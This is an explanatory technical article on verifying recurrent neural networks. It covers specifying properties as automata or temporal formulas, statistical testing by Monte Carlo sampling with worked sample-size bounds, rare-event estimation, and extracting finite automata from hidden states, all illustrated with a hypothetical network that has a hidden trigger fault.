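# Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks by Monte Carlo Sampling and Automaton Extraction

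## What it means to verify a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time. After each item it updates a vector called the hidden state, which is all that later steps retain of the earlier items. Engineers use RNNs to recognise speech, classify text, forecast prices and control machines. Verifying an RNN means establishing, with a stated kind of guarantee, that its behaviour meets a precise requirement. Some methods run the network on many random sequences and draw a statistical conclusion. Others extract a finite automaton, a much simpler machine that approximates the network's behaviour, and analyse the automaton.

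Stating the requirement precisely is often the hard part of verification. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give the example of an animal classifier. It is extremely difficult to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably no longer need the network. Narrower requirements are easier to state. For example, a small change to the input should not change the classification, a credit decision should not depend on sensitive features, and a controller should bring a variable back below its critical threshold soon after the variable exceeds it.

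Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reserve "verification" for techniques whose results carry a provable guarantee, though these guarantees differ in strength. A Boolean guarantee confirms the property or produces an input that violates it. An approximate guarantee bounds the answer from above or below. When a mathematical proof is too hard to obtain, a statistical guarantee quantifies the possible error in the conclusion. Ordinary testing offers no provable guarantee and instead builds confidence from well-chosen cases. Random sampling resembles testing in practice, but samples from a known distribution support a statistical guarantee.

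### The network and its language

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) defines an RNN that classifies strings as an initial hidden state h₀, an update function f and an output function g. On the string a₁a₂…aₙ, the network computes h₁ = f(h₀, a₁), then h₂ = f(h₁, a₂), and so on to hₙ. It accepts the string if g(hₙ) = 1 and rejects it if g(hₙ) = 0. The language of a network R, written L(R), is the set of all strings R accepts.

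In the simplest architecture, the update is f(h, x) = σ(W·h + U·x + b), where x is a vector encoding the current symbol, W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) have a more complicated f but fit the same scheme. Most networks output a score, which g compares with a threshold. In a spam filter, a higher threshold lets more spam through but blocks fewer genuine messages. The language therefore depends on the threshold, and any verification result holds only for the threshold used.

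Bollig suggests viewing an RNN as an automaton with infinitely many states, since its hidden state can be any vector of real numbers. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) works the same way but with finitely many states. It has one starting state, a set of accepting states, and exactly one transition for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if the string's transitions lead from the starting state to an accepting one. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings. RNNs can in general also represent non-regular languages.

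### A property as an automaton

For example, a network that reads strings over the alphabet {0, 1} might be required never to accept a string containing 000. A DFA for the permitted strings, P, only has to count the 0s at the end of the input so far and remember whether the count has ever reached three.

| State of P | String read so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
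| 0 | empty, or ends in 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | ends in a single 0 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | ends in exactly two 0s | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | contains 000 | 3 | 3 | no |

A hypothetical network N accepts every string without 000 and rejects every string that contains it, with one exception. N accepts any string that begins with twenty 1s followed by 000. We include this fault so that the following sections can apply their methods to the same case.

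The network N must satisfy the inclusion L(N) ⊆ L(P), meaning that every string it accepts is permitted. A counterexample is a string in L(N) but outside L(P), and the shortest one here is twenty 1s followed by 000. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use inclusion because it suits partial requirements. Their example is a network meant to recognise valid XML documents, which do not form a regular language. A DFA can still express the weaker rule that every opening tag from a fixed list has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. Two identical opening tags followed by one matching closing tag satisfy this rule but are not valid XML, so a network that wrongly accepts them could still pass the check.

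Inclusion does not rule out wrong rejections, since a network that rejected every string would satisfy it. To look for wrong rejections, Khmelnitsky and colleagues start from an automaton for the strings that the network must accept, swap its accepting and non-accepting states, invert the network's outputs and run the same check. Equivalence, L(R) = L(A), requires inclusion in both directions. It makes sense only where A describes the intended language completely, and it can hold only if the network's language is regular, which they expect to be rare in practice.

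### Properties over time

Most people would rather write requirements in linear temporal logic than as transition tables, because the logic is closer to ordinary speech. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi examine what its operators mean when a sequence has an end. "Always φ" holds at a position if φ holds there and at every later position up to the last. "Eventually φ" holds if φ holds there or at some later position. "Next φ" holds if there is a following position and φ holds at it. For a classifier, the positions are the symbols of the string. For a controller, they can be pairs of an input and the network's output, so that a formula constrains the whole run.

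Temporal formulas can behave unexpectedly at the end of a finite sequence. On an infinite sequence, "always eventually φ" means that φ recurs forever, but on a finite one it means only that φ holds at the last position. "Next" can also cause problems there. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) describes a delivery robot with the rule that whenever its battery is low, it must charge at the next instant. A run in which the battery is low at the final instant breaks this rule, whatever else happens in the run, because there is no next instant in which to charge.

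The same thing can happen with 000. One correct formula is "always, it is not the case that there is a 0 now, a 0 next and a 0 after that". It is not equivalent to "always, if there is a 0 now and a 0 next, then there is a 1 after that", though a reader might think so. The two disagree on the string 100, which contains no 000 but ends before the required 1, making the second formula false. Checking N against that formula would wrongly count accepting 100 as an error in N, when the mistake is in the specification. The usual remedy is a "weak next", which counts as true when the sequence is over.

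Every formula of this logic has an equivalent DFA, and *DeepDFA* (2026) relies on this to bring temporal rules into deep learning. The size of the DFA can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, according to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023). Some DFAs have no equivalent formula. For example, a two-state DFA can check whether a string has even length, which De Giacomo and Vardi list among the properties that the temporal logic cannot express. DFAs are therefore more general, and a checking method that takes a DFA as input also covers temporal formulas.

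### Robustness, and what "sound" means

Robustness concerns inputs close to one particular input. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, take a sequence of numerical vectors that the network classifies correctly and let every vector move by up to a fixed distance. The network is robust at that sequence if no combination of these moves changes the label. The sequence keeps its length, so the possible inputs form one bounded region. Symbols in a string can't move by a small amount, so the corresponding question for strings is whether replacing, adding or deleting a few symbols changes the answer.

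Their verifier computes a lower limit on the score of the correct label and upper limits on the scores of all the others. If the lower limit is above every upper limit, it returns "Verified". Otherwise it tries to tighten the limits, and returns "Unknown" when it runs out of ways to do so. The method is sound, because it never declares a property satisfied when it is not, but incomplete, because it can fail to confirm a property that does hold. Lin and Hong illustrate this with made-up figures. The correct label scores at least 0.18 and another label at most 0.21, so the verifier cannot yet confirm that the network is robust. It then splits the range of one neuron at zero and computes new limits for each half. These are 0.23 against 0.19 in one half and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other, so the network is verified. The network was already robust before the split, so an "Unknown" result is not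 evidence of a fault.

Random sampling, by contrast, finds only genuine counterexamples, because the network itself accepted each string. But a run that finds none does not prove the property, so sampling is not sound in this sense. The statistical guarantee limits how wrong a pass can be.

### Whether a property holds, and how often

The yes-or-no answer for N is "no", which doesn't show how rare the trigger is. Among random strings of any fixed length of at least 23 symbols, with 0 and 1 equally likely at each position, one in 2²³ = 8,388,608 begins with the trigger. A network that accepted every string containing 000 would also get a "no".

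Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, define a qualitative and a quantitative task. For both, the user supplies a condition on the input sequences, a condition on the output sequences and a length. The qualitative task is to decide whether every permitted input leads to a permitted output. The quantitative task is to compute the share, measured by volume, of the outputs reachable from permitted inputs that satisfy the output condition. They consider this share far more useful than the yes-or-no answer.

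Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the same preference when verifying RNN controllers, because two controllers may both be "unsafe" yet differ widely in how often they act unsafely. They fix the controller's current observation and ask what fraction of the hidden states that real histories can produce leads to an undesired action. They prove that calculating this fraction exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so they estimate it from samples.

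A frequency is meaningful only relative to a distribution of inputs, and it can be irrelevant if that distribution is the wrong one. A frequency of one in 8.4 million is reassuring if the inputs to N really are fair coin flips, but not if someone who knows the trigger can type it in.

### Why sequences are harder than single inputs

Strings have no maximum length, so a network that reads them has an unbounded input space, unlike a network that classifies images of one size, whose input space is enormous but bounded. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 binary strings of length at most n, counting the empty string. A tester with a fast computer could run N on all 8,388,607 strings of up to 22 symbols and find no violation, because the first one appears at length 23. If the trigger were sixty 1s, the same exhaustive search would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ strings before reaching a violation. No finite set of tests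 covers every length, and Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide for every RNN whether it accepts any string at all.

The fault in N also depends on earlier input. The 000 that N fails to reject is identical to the 000 in any string it correctly rejects, and only the hidden state left by the twenty 1s differs. Liang and colleagues explain that verifiers for feed-forward networks, which have no memory, do not carry over directly to RNNs because each step of an RNN depends on the results of earlier steps as well as on the current input.

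One could also check hidden states instead of strings, by showing that no vector in a chosen region leads to a bad output. Simple regions such as boxes usually include vectors that no actual sequence produces, and Marzari and Marchesini point out that a violation at such a vector is a false alarm. Defining the region exactly would require knowing every hidden state the network can reach, and finding those states is most of the original verification problem.

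### Inclusion between two automata

Between two DFAs, by contrast, inclusion is easy to decide. Let A be an automaton standing in for the network and P the automaton for the property. The procedure runs both on the same input and keeps track of the pair of states they are in:

1. Start with the pair of starting states.
2. Take a pair that has not yet had its turn. If A's state is accepting and P's is not, stop: the symbols on the path to this pair spell a counterexample.
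3. Otherwise follow every symbol of the alphabet in both automata at once, and add any new pair to the list.
4. If the list runs out with no bad pair, L(A) ⊆ L(P).

In automata theory, these pairs form the product of the two machines. If A has m states and P has n, there are at most m·n pairs, so the search always ends. A passing result holds for strings of every length, because longer strings can only lead back to pairs already examined. Examining the pairs in order of distance from the start also finds a shortest counterexample, if one exists.

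N's language happens to be regular, so this can be worked out in full. Its smallest DFA has 28 states. Twenty-one count the opening 1s, from none to twenty, and two more track the first and second 0 after exactly twenty 1s. One state accepts everything once the trigger is complete. The remaining four copy P's states and handle strings that can no longer complete the trigger. Combining the 28 states with P's four gives 112 pairs, of which the search can reach only 28. Exactly one of these is bad, and the path to it spells twenty 1s followed by 000, which the earlier test of more than eight million strings missed.

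The same search on the network itself would generally fail because the list of pairs would keep growing. Each pair would consist of a hidden vector and a state of P, and different strings would usually lead to at least slightly different vectors. Replacing the network with an automaton avoids this problem, but the verdict then applies to the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe two ways the verdict can be wrong about the network. One is a spurious counterexample, a string that the automaton accepts and the network does not. Running the network once on the string shows whether the counterexample is spurious.

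A false pass is harder to detect. If the automaton accepts every string that the network accepts, a pass also holds for the network, since L(N) ⊆ L(A) and L(A) ⊆ L(P) together give L(N) ⊆ L(P). The first inclusion is hard to establish. An extraction method that compared its automaton with N only on strings of up to 22 symbols could return P itself, which agrees with N on all of them. The product search would then find no bad pair, even though the network still had the fault.

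## Estimating how often a network breaks a property

Monte Carlo sampling estimates a frequency from random trials. To apply it to a network R and a property given as a DFA P, a tester chooses a sampling distribution, which is a rule for drawing strings at random. The tester draws n strings independently, runs both R and P on each one, and counts the violations, which are strings that R accepts and P rejects. If there are m violations, the fraction m/n estimates the violation probability v, the chance that a string drawn by the same rule is a violation. The procedure uses only R's accept-or-reject output, so it works for any architecture and doesn't require access to the weights.

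In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso, like Liang and colleagues, prefer probabilistic properties to yes-or-no ones. They expect that sampling will need to be combined with symbolic methods, which analyze whole sets of inputs at once.

### How many samples an estimate needs

The fraction m/n varies from one batch of strings to the next. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to stray from v:

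Pr(|m/n − v| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the chance that the estimate is off by the error tolerance ε or more. To keep that chance below a chosen failure probability δ, it is enough to make the right side at most δ, which gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.689, and dividing by 2ε² = 0.0002 gives 18,445 strings. A tester who runs that many and counts 369 violations, or 2%, can report that v lies between 1% and 3%. If many testers followed this procedure independently, we would expect no more than about one in twenty to report a range that misses v. The δ of 0.05 limits this error rate and is not the probability that the network is faulty.

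Increasing precision takes far more samples than increasing confidence. Halving ε quadruples n, whereas cutting δ by a factor of 100, from 0.05 to 0.0005, only raises n from 18,445 to 41,471. The required n doesn't depend on the number of possible strings or the size of the network. Likewise, an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a city to reach the same margin of error.

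### When no violation turns up

Often the tester doesn't need to know v exactly and only wants to rule out a value of ε or more. If v is at least ε, the chance that n strings contain no violation is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The exponential bound falls to δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 strings, about a sixtieth of the earlier number. If all 300 pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that v is below 1%. Since ln 20 is close to 3, n strings without a violation rule out any rate above roughly 3/n at this confidence level.

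The test needs fewer samples because it doesn't try to estimate the violation rate precisely. It stops at the first violation, which gives the tester a genuine counterexample but only a rough idea of how common such strings are.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe a sampling test that stops at the first violation and otherwise returns "Property satisfied", meaning that v is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They take the number of strings from Hoeffding's inequality, but their formula swaps ε and δ (which they write as γ). The swap makes no difference in their experiments, where both equal 0.0005. At those values the formula requires about 16.6 million strings, whereas under the zero-failure bound 15,202 strings without a violation are enough for the same conclusion.

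The choice of bound affects how slow sampling looks. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the test on 138 pairs of a trained network and a property, with a limit of ten minutes each, and found a violation in 122 of them. The average run took 92 seconds and about 286,000 queries to the network. At that rate, a full test of 16.6 million strings would take about an hour and a half, so the 16 runs without a violation could hardly have finished. A test of 15,202 strings would take about five seconds and give the same guarantee, though it would be more likely to miss the rarer violations.

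Algorithms that learn automata from a network use the same kind of test to compare their current hypothesis with it.

### Drawing random strings

There are infinitely many strings, so a sampler can't give each of them the same chance. The usual one, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues also use, builds a string symbol by symbol. Before each symbol it stops with probability p, and otherwise it picks a symbol a with probability p(a). A string w = a₁a₂…aₙ therefore has probability

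P(w) = p(a₁)·p(a₂)·…·p(aₙ)·(1 − p)ⁿ·p.

The mean length is 1/p − 1 and the variance is (1 − p)/p². With p = 0.05, the mean is 19 symbols and the standard deviation is about 19.5. One string in twenty is empty, about half have 13 symbols or fewer, and roughly six in a thousand have 100 or more.

Both bounds apply only to the next string from this sampler, and few real inputs look like independent random symbols. If a spam filter that processes text letter by letter were tested this way, the test strings would almost never include an English sentence, so passing the test would provide almost no evidence of how the filter behaves on email.

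A network can pass the test just because it accepts very few strings. A violation has to be a string that the network accepts, so v can't exceed the share of random strings that it accepts. If a network for recognising XML documents accepts one random string in 100,000, it will almost certainly pass a test with ε = 0.001 for any property, including one that forbids every string. Testers can avoid this by sampling real documents or randomly altered versions of them, but the guarantee then covers only strings produced that way. Khmelnitsky and colleagues list the same difficulty among the drawbacks of sampling, since a useful distribution would somehow have to reflect both the network and the property.

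### The hidden fault under test

The network N from the previous section wrongly accepts strings that begin with twenty 1s followed by 000. Take the sampler with p = 0.05 and with 0 and 1 equally likely. To produce a violation, it must continue and pick the right symbol 23 times in a row. Each time the chance is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so

v = 0.475²³ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 3.7 in 100 million.

A tester who chooses ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 needs ln(100)/0.001, or 4,606 strings. About 56% of the strings from this sampler contain 000, so the test exercises the property, and N will reject roughly 2,570 forbidden strings. The chance that any of the 4,606 strings begins with the trigger is about 1 in 5,900, so N almost surely passes, and the tester reports with 99% confidence that its violation probability is below 0.001. This claim is true, since the actual probability is about 27,000 times smaller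 than that bound, but N still has the fault.

Longer strings would hardly help. Even if the sampler never stopped before the 23rd symbol, only one string in 8.4 million would begin with the trigger. The way symbols follow one another matters far more. Suppose the sampler repeats the previous symbol with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Overall, 0 and 1 are still equally common, but long runs are now ordinary, and the violation probability becomes

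v = 0.5 × 0.9²¹ × 0.1 × 0.95²³ ≈ 0.0017,

or one string in 595. A test of 4,606 strings from this sampler would expose the fault with a probability above 99.9%.

The two tests use the same network and differ only in the input distribution. If N reads a sensor that stays on or off for long stretches, the second sampler is closer to its real inputs, and a pass under the first would be badly misleading. The tester could not detect this from either bound.

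### Sampling hidden states

Tests that start from hidden states instead of strings, such as the controller checks by Marzari and Marchesini, have the same issue. Most vectors drawn uniformly from the whole hidden-state space don't correspond to any real history.

Their tool, RNN-ProVe, addresses this by training a classifier to recognise feasible hidden states, using records of which hidden states occur in which situations while the controller learns its task. To verify a behaviour, the tool draws candidate vectors uniformly, discards those the classifier rejects, and measures the violation rate among the rest.

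The filter made a large difference in a task where an agent must cross a grid without hitting obstacles. For a 4 × 4 grid and a network with a hidden state of four numbers, an exact calculation put the average violation rate at 1.44%. Sampling a million vectors without the filter gave 23.87%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million samples estimate a rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 99% confidence, so 23.87% was a precise estimate of the rate over all the sampled vectors, including those the filter would have removed. RNN-ProVe kept 127,359 of its million candidates and estimated the rate at 1.42%.

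Marzari and Marchesini divide the error tolerance into three parts: the classifier's error rate on a validation set, the uncertainty in that error rate, and the sampling error in the violation rate. In their worked example, these are 1%, 2% and 2%, for a total of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the second and third parts. For 99.9% confidence overall, it requires 10,368 validation cases and the same number of hidden states that pass the filter.

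Adding up the parts may understate the classifier's influence. The filter kept only about one candidate in eight, so if the classifier misclassifies 1% of all candidates, its mistakes could make up as much as 8% of those kept. On the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids, the classifier was right in more than 99.9% of validation cases, and the results were close to the exact ones.

On the 16 × 16 grid, the exact method had not finished after 45 minutes, so there is no exact rate to check the estimate against. RNN-ProVe took about 0.02 seconds and reported a violation rate of 0.79%, with a tolerance of 2.61 percentage points. This result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 3.4%.

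Sampling strings and running the network on them needs no such filter, because this produces only hidden states the network can reach. The tester still has to choose the distribution of strings.

### State properties and temporal properties

Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, ask how much sampling different kinds of property require. They model an RNN's behaviour as a labelled transition system, a collection of states connected by labelled steps. The RNN's hidden states can serve as the states and its input symbols as the labels, much as Bollig describes an RNN as an automaton with infinitely many states.

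The safety properties are written in linear temporal logic and require that something bad never happens. A state property concerns individual states. For a network that predicts the next character of a text, it might require that the character with the highest predicted probability is always printable. A temporal property concerns the order of states along a run. For the same network, it might require that a closing bracket follows every opening bracket within 50 characters.

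Vengertsev and Sherman tested two next-character networks and judged that both satisfied the properties too rarely to count as safe. Both networks satisfied the state properties better than the temporal ones. Sampling worked well for state properties, where it often had to explore only a small fraction of the network's model. For temporal properties, it had to analyse up to 20% of the computations.

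The satisfaction rates may differ partly because some are measured over single states and others over whole runs. Suppose a network has a 0.1% chance of breaking a condition at each step, independently of the other steps. It then satisfies the condition in 99.9% of single states. With the same error rate, a run of 100 steps has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one violation, so the condition holds throughout only about 90% of runs.

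The 20% figure is harder to interpret, because neither of the bounds above depends on the size of the space. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 27,000 strings of three characters and 810,000 strings of four. In both cases, 18,445 samples are enough to estimate a rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That is 68% of the three-character strings but only 2.3% of the four-character ones, and less than 0.1% of the five-character ones. The percentage of the space that needs to be sampled therefore depends mostly on how large a space the experimenters chose. The 20% figure does not imply that temporal properties always require a fifth of all runs, which would be more than 10¹⁴ runs for strings of ten characters.

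Temporal properties can still take more computation to test. Each sample is a whole run, which takes many steps, while a state property may need only one. Some temporal failures, like N's, also depend on a long and specific sequence of events, so the tolerance must be very small for the test to detect them.

### Rare violations

If each string is a violation with probability v, a tester has to draw 1/v strings on average to see the first one. For N under the fair sampler, this is about 27 million. Estimating v accurately takes more strings. The standard deviation of m/n is √(v(1 − v)/n), which is about 1/√(vn) as a fraction of v when v is small. An error of 10% therefore requires vn = 100, or about a hundred observed violations. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives engineers the same rule, that estimating a failure probability of around 10⁻ʳ with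 a 10% error takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. Estimating N's violation rate this precisely would take about 2.7 billion strings.

Hoeffding's inequality is of little use at such rates. It holds for every v, including those near one half, where m/n varies most, so it greatly overstates the variation when v is tiny. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of N's rate with 95% confidence, the inequality requires more than 10¹⁷ strings.

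One remedy is importance sampling. The tester draws strings from a distribution that produces violations more often, then corrects for this by weighting each violation by the string's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. For N, the new sampler could repeat the previous symbol with probability 0.9 for the first 23 symbols, then return to fair coin flips. Every violation then has the same weight, about 1/46,000. About 60,000 strings yield around a hundred violations, which is enough for a 10% error, and the weighted count still estimates the original rate of 3.7 in 100 million.

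That sampler works because we knew about the fault and chose the sampler to trigger it. A sampler that tended to alternate between 0 and 1 would almost never produce twenty 1s in a row, so the estimate would be zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that importance sampling in general has to search for explicit inputs that cause the behaviour. When such inputs are very hard to find, the method will probably fail to give a positive estimate.

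A second remedy, splitting, reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. Engineers know one form of it as subset simulation. As *SCARCE* (2026) describes, the tester needs a score that reaches a threshold exactly when the failure occurs, and then sets a series of lower thresholds. The failure probability v equals the probability of passing the first threshold, times the probability of passing the second given the first, and so on to the last. If each step has a probability of about 0.1, eight steps are enough for an event with a probability of one in 100 million. The amount of computation grows with the logarithm of 1/v instead of with 1/v.

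For N, the score could be the number of symbols at the start of the string that match the trigger. Each further match has a probability of 0.475 given the previous ones. A tester who uses 1,000 strings to estimate each of the 23 probabilities runs N 23,000 times and estimates v with an error of about 16%, if the strings at each level are independent. Plain sampling would need about a billion strings for the same accuracy.

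In practice the strings are not independent, because the method fills each level by randomly changing the samples that passed the previous threshold and keeping only those that still pass. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, note that when failures occur in several separate regions, the samples can get trapped in one of them, making the estimate wrong. They choose the intermediate levels so that samples survive in several directions.

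For hidden faults, the bigger obstacle is choosing the score. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't count matching symbols and has to score strings another way, such as by how close the network comes to accepting a string that contains 000. This helps only if the network's output changes gradually as the string approaches the trigger. If N rejects 000 just as firmly after nineteen 1s as after none, passing the lower thresholds doesn't bring a string closer to the trigger, and splitting does no better than plain sampling.

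### Estimates from the network's internals

Some methods try to avoid searching for failing inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* proposes activation extrapolation. This method runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the vectors the model computes just before its output, and calculates how often the rare output would occur under that distribution. The estimate can be positive even if the output never appeared in the sample.

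Its first such method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each vector into a part that points towards the rare output and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 runs give 100 million combinations. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, and that the estimate can be biased if the vectors are not Gaussian. The probabilities in that paper's experiments lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which includes N's 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. The experiments used language models, but the idea could also work for RNNs, because an RNN's final hidden state is also a vector that directly determines the output.

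Understanding the network better can save even more runs. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives an invented example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each true of one input in a million. The failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating its rate by direct sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. A researcher who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs. We used similar reasoning to find N's violation rate. We knew the rule behind the fault, so we could multiply 0.475 by itself 23 times without running N.

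ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and not from a sample of its behaviour. It conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation that lets a mechanistic method do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The conjecture does not imply that anyone can find the explanation, so ARC also has a second version, in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network is trained.

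*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the expected output of feed-forward networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. The method starts from the distribution of all inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means and covariances of the neurons' values, along with higher-order terms that describe how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

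Trained RNNs are a harder case. An RNN that reads 100 symbols is equivalent to a feed-forward network with 100 layers that all share the same weights. Wu and colleagues assume each layer has its own random weights, and conjecture that their method's error grows with the ratio of depth to width.

ARC has also studied trained RNNs, although very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* includes RNNs that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest has ten weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to point to the smaller one. ARC showed from the weights that the network in effect compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on the region in which the inputs lie. In the regions where the network can go wrong, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only when the inputs fall in a thin wedge between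 the line x₀ = x₁ and the network's dividing line, a₀x₀ = a₁x₁.

ARC assumes Gaussian inputs, which make every direction in the plane equally likely, so the error rate is the fraction of the circle that the wedge covers. This is about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar accuracy.

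This advantage disappears quickly as the networks grow. For an RNN with 32 weights that reads three numbers, ARC's analysis was only about as efficient as sampling. The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found neurons in it that keep track of the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC published the problem as a challenge to other researchers.

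## Extracting an automaton from the hidden states

A network that has learned a simple rule may return repeatedly to nearly the same hidden states. To reject strings containing 000, for example, it only has to distinguish the same four cases as P. Its hidden vectors may then fall into four tight groups, one for each case. If each group becomes a state of a DFA, the product search can check that DFA against a property for strings of every length.

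Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata from small networks in this way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a version with these steps:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
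2. Divide the recorded vectors into k groups with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. For each group and symbol, count how often the next hidden state falls into each group, and keep only the most frequent destination.
4. Mark a group as accepting if the network accepts at its vectors.
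5. Minimise the DFA by merging states that lead to the same answers on every continuation.

Keeping the counts in step 3 as probabilities would give a Markov chain instead of a DFA.

### A worked example

Suppose the hidden state of N, our network with the hidden fault, consists of two numbers. We run N on the strings 0000, 00010, 00011, 001, 01 and 100, record every hidden state it passes through, and set k = 5.

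| Group | Strings read so far, with the hidden state after each | N's answer | Next group on 0 | Next group on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty (0.10, 0.10); 1 (0.12, 0.08); 01 (0.13, 0.11); 001 (0.09, 0.12) | accept | B | A |
| B | 0 (0.40, 0.10); 10 (0.42, 0.12) | accept | C | A |
| C | 00 (0.70, 0.12); 100 (0.68, 0.14) | accept | D | A |
| D | 000 (0.92, 0.85); 0000 (0.90, 0.87); 00010 (0.91, 0.86) | reject | D | E |
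| E | 0001 (0.70, 0.95); 00011 (0.72, 0.93) | reject | D | E |

The last two columns come from comparing strings. For example, adding a 0 to 00 gives 000, so C leads to D on 0. Groups D and E both reject and lead only to each other, so minimisation merges them. The four remaining states are those of P, the DFA for strings without 000.

A smaller k can produce an incorrect automaton. With k = 3, the algorithm also puts B and C in one group. On 0, this group has two recorded moves to itself (from 0 to 00 and from 10 to 100) and one to the rejecting group (from 00 to 000). The majority rule discards the move to the rejecting group, so the automaton accepts every string. Checking it against P then produces the counterexample 000, which is spurious because N rejects 000. If k is larger than necessary, minimisation can usually remove the surplus states.

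### Grid cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, group hidden states with a fixed grid. They divide the range of each neuron into q equal intervals, so a network with n hidden neurons has qⁿ cells. The search starts in the cell of the initial hidden state and tries each symbol. A cell reached for the first time becomes a new DFA state, and the vector that reached it represents the whole cell. If a symbol leads to a cell already visited, the algorithm adds a transition and searches no further along that path. The search usually visits only a small part of the grid.

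Different values of q can produce different DFAs from the same network, and several of them may classify the whole training set correctly. Of these, Omlin and Giles recommend the DFA extracted with the smallest q. In their experiments, it also had the fewest states. They tested this rule on 25 networks trained on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state DFA. On random strings of length 1,000, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average and the recommended DFAs 0.02%. The other DFAs that fitted the training set misclassified 4.41%.

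The DFA's higher accuracy helps someone who wants to recover the original language, but it is a problem for verification, because the DFA describes what the network should have learned better than it describes the network. If the network is wrong on 4.59% of the strings and the DFA on 0.02%, the two must disagree on at least 4.57%. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) attributes such network errors on long strings to unstable internal states. A network's hidden vector can gradually drift away from its group, whereas a DFA is always exactly in one of its states.

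### Kolen's objection

In automata theory, two hidden states are the same state only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Kolen objects in *Fool's Gold* that extraction methods ignore this definition when they group vectors by distance. Some networks are sensitive to initial conditions: tiny differences between their hidden states grow exponentially. If the gap doubles at every step, two vectors that start 0.001 apart are more than 0.5 apart after nine steps.

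Kolen demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units that runs without input. He starts it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, some points give one output and some the other. By the fiftieth, they have spread over the whole region in which the network's states eventually move. A finer grid only delays the problem, since a cell of any size can contain points that later separate. To an observer who sees only the cells, a deterministic network then appears to change state at random.

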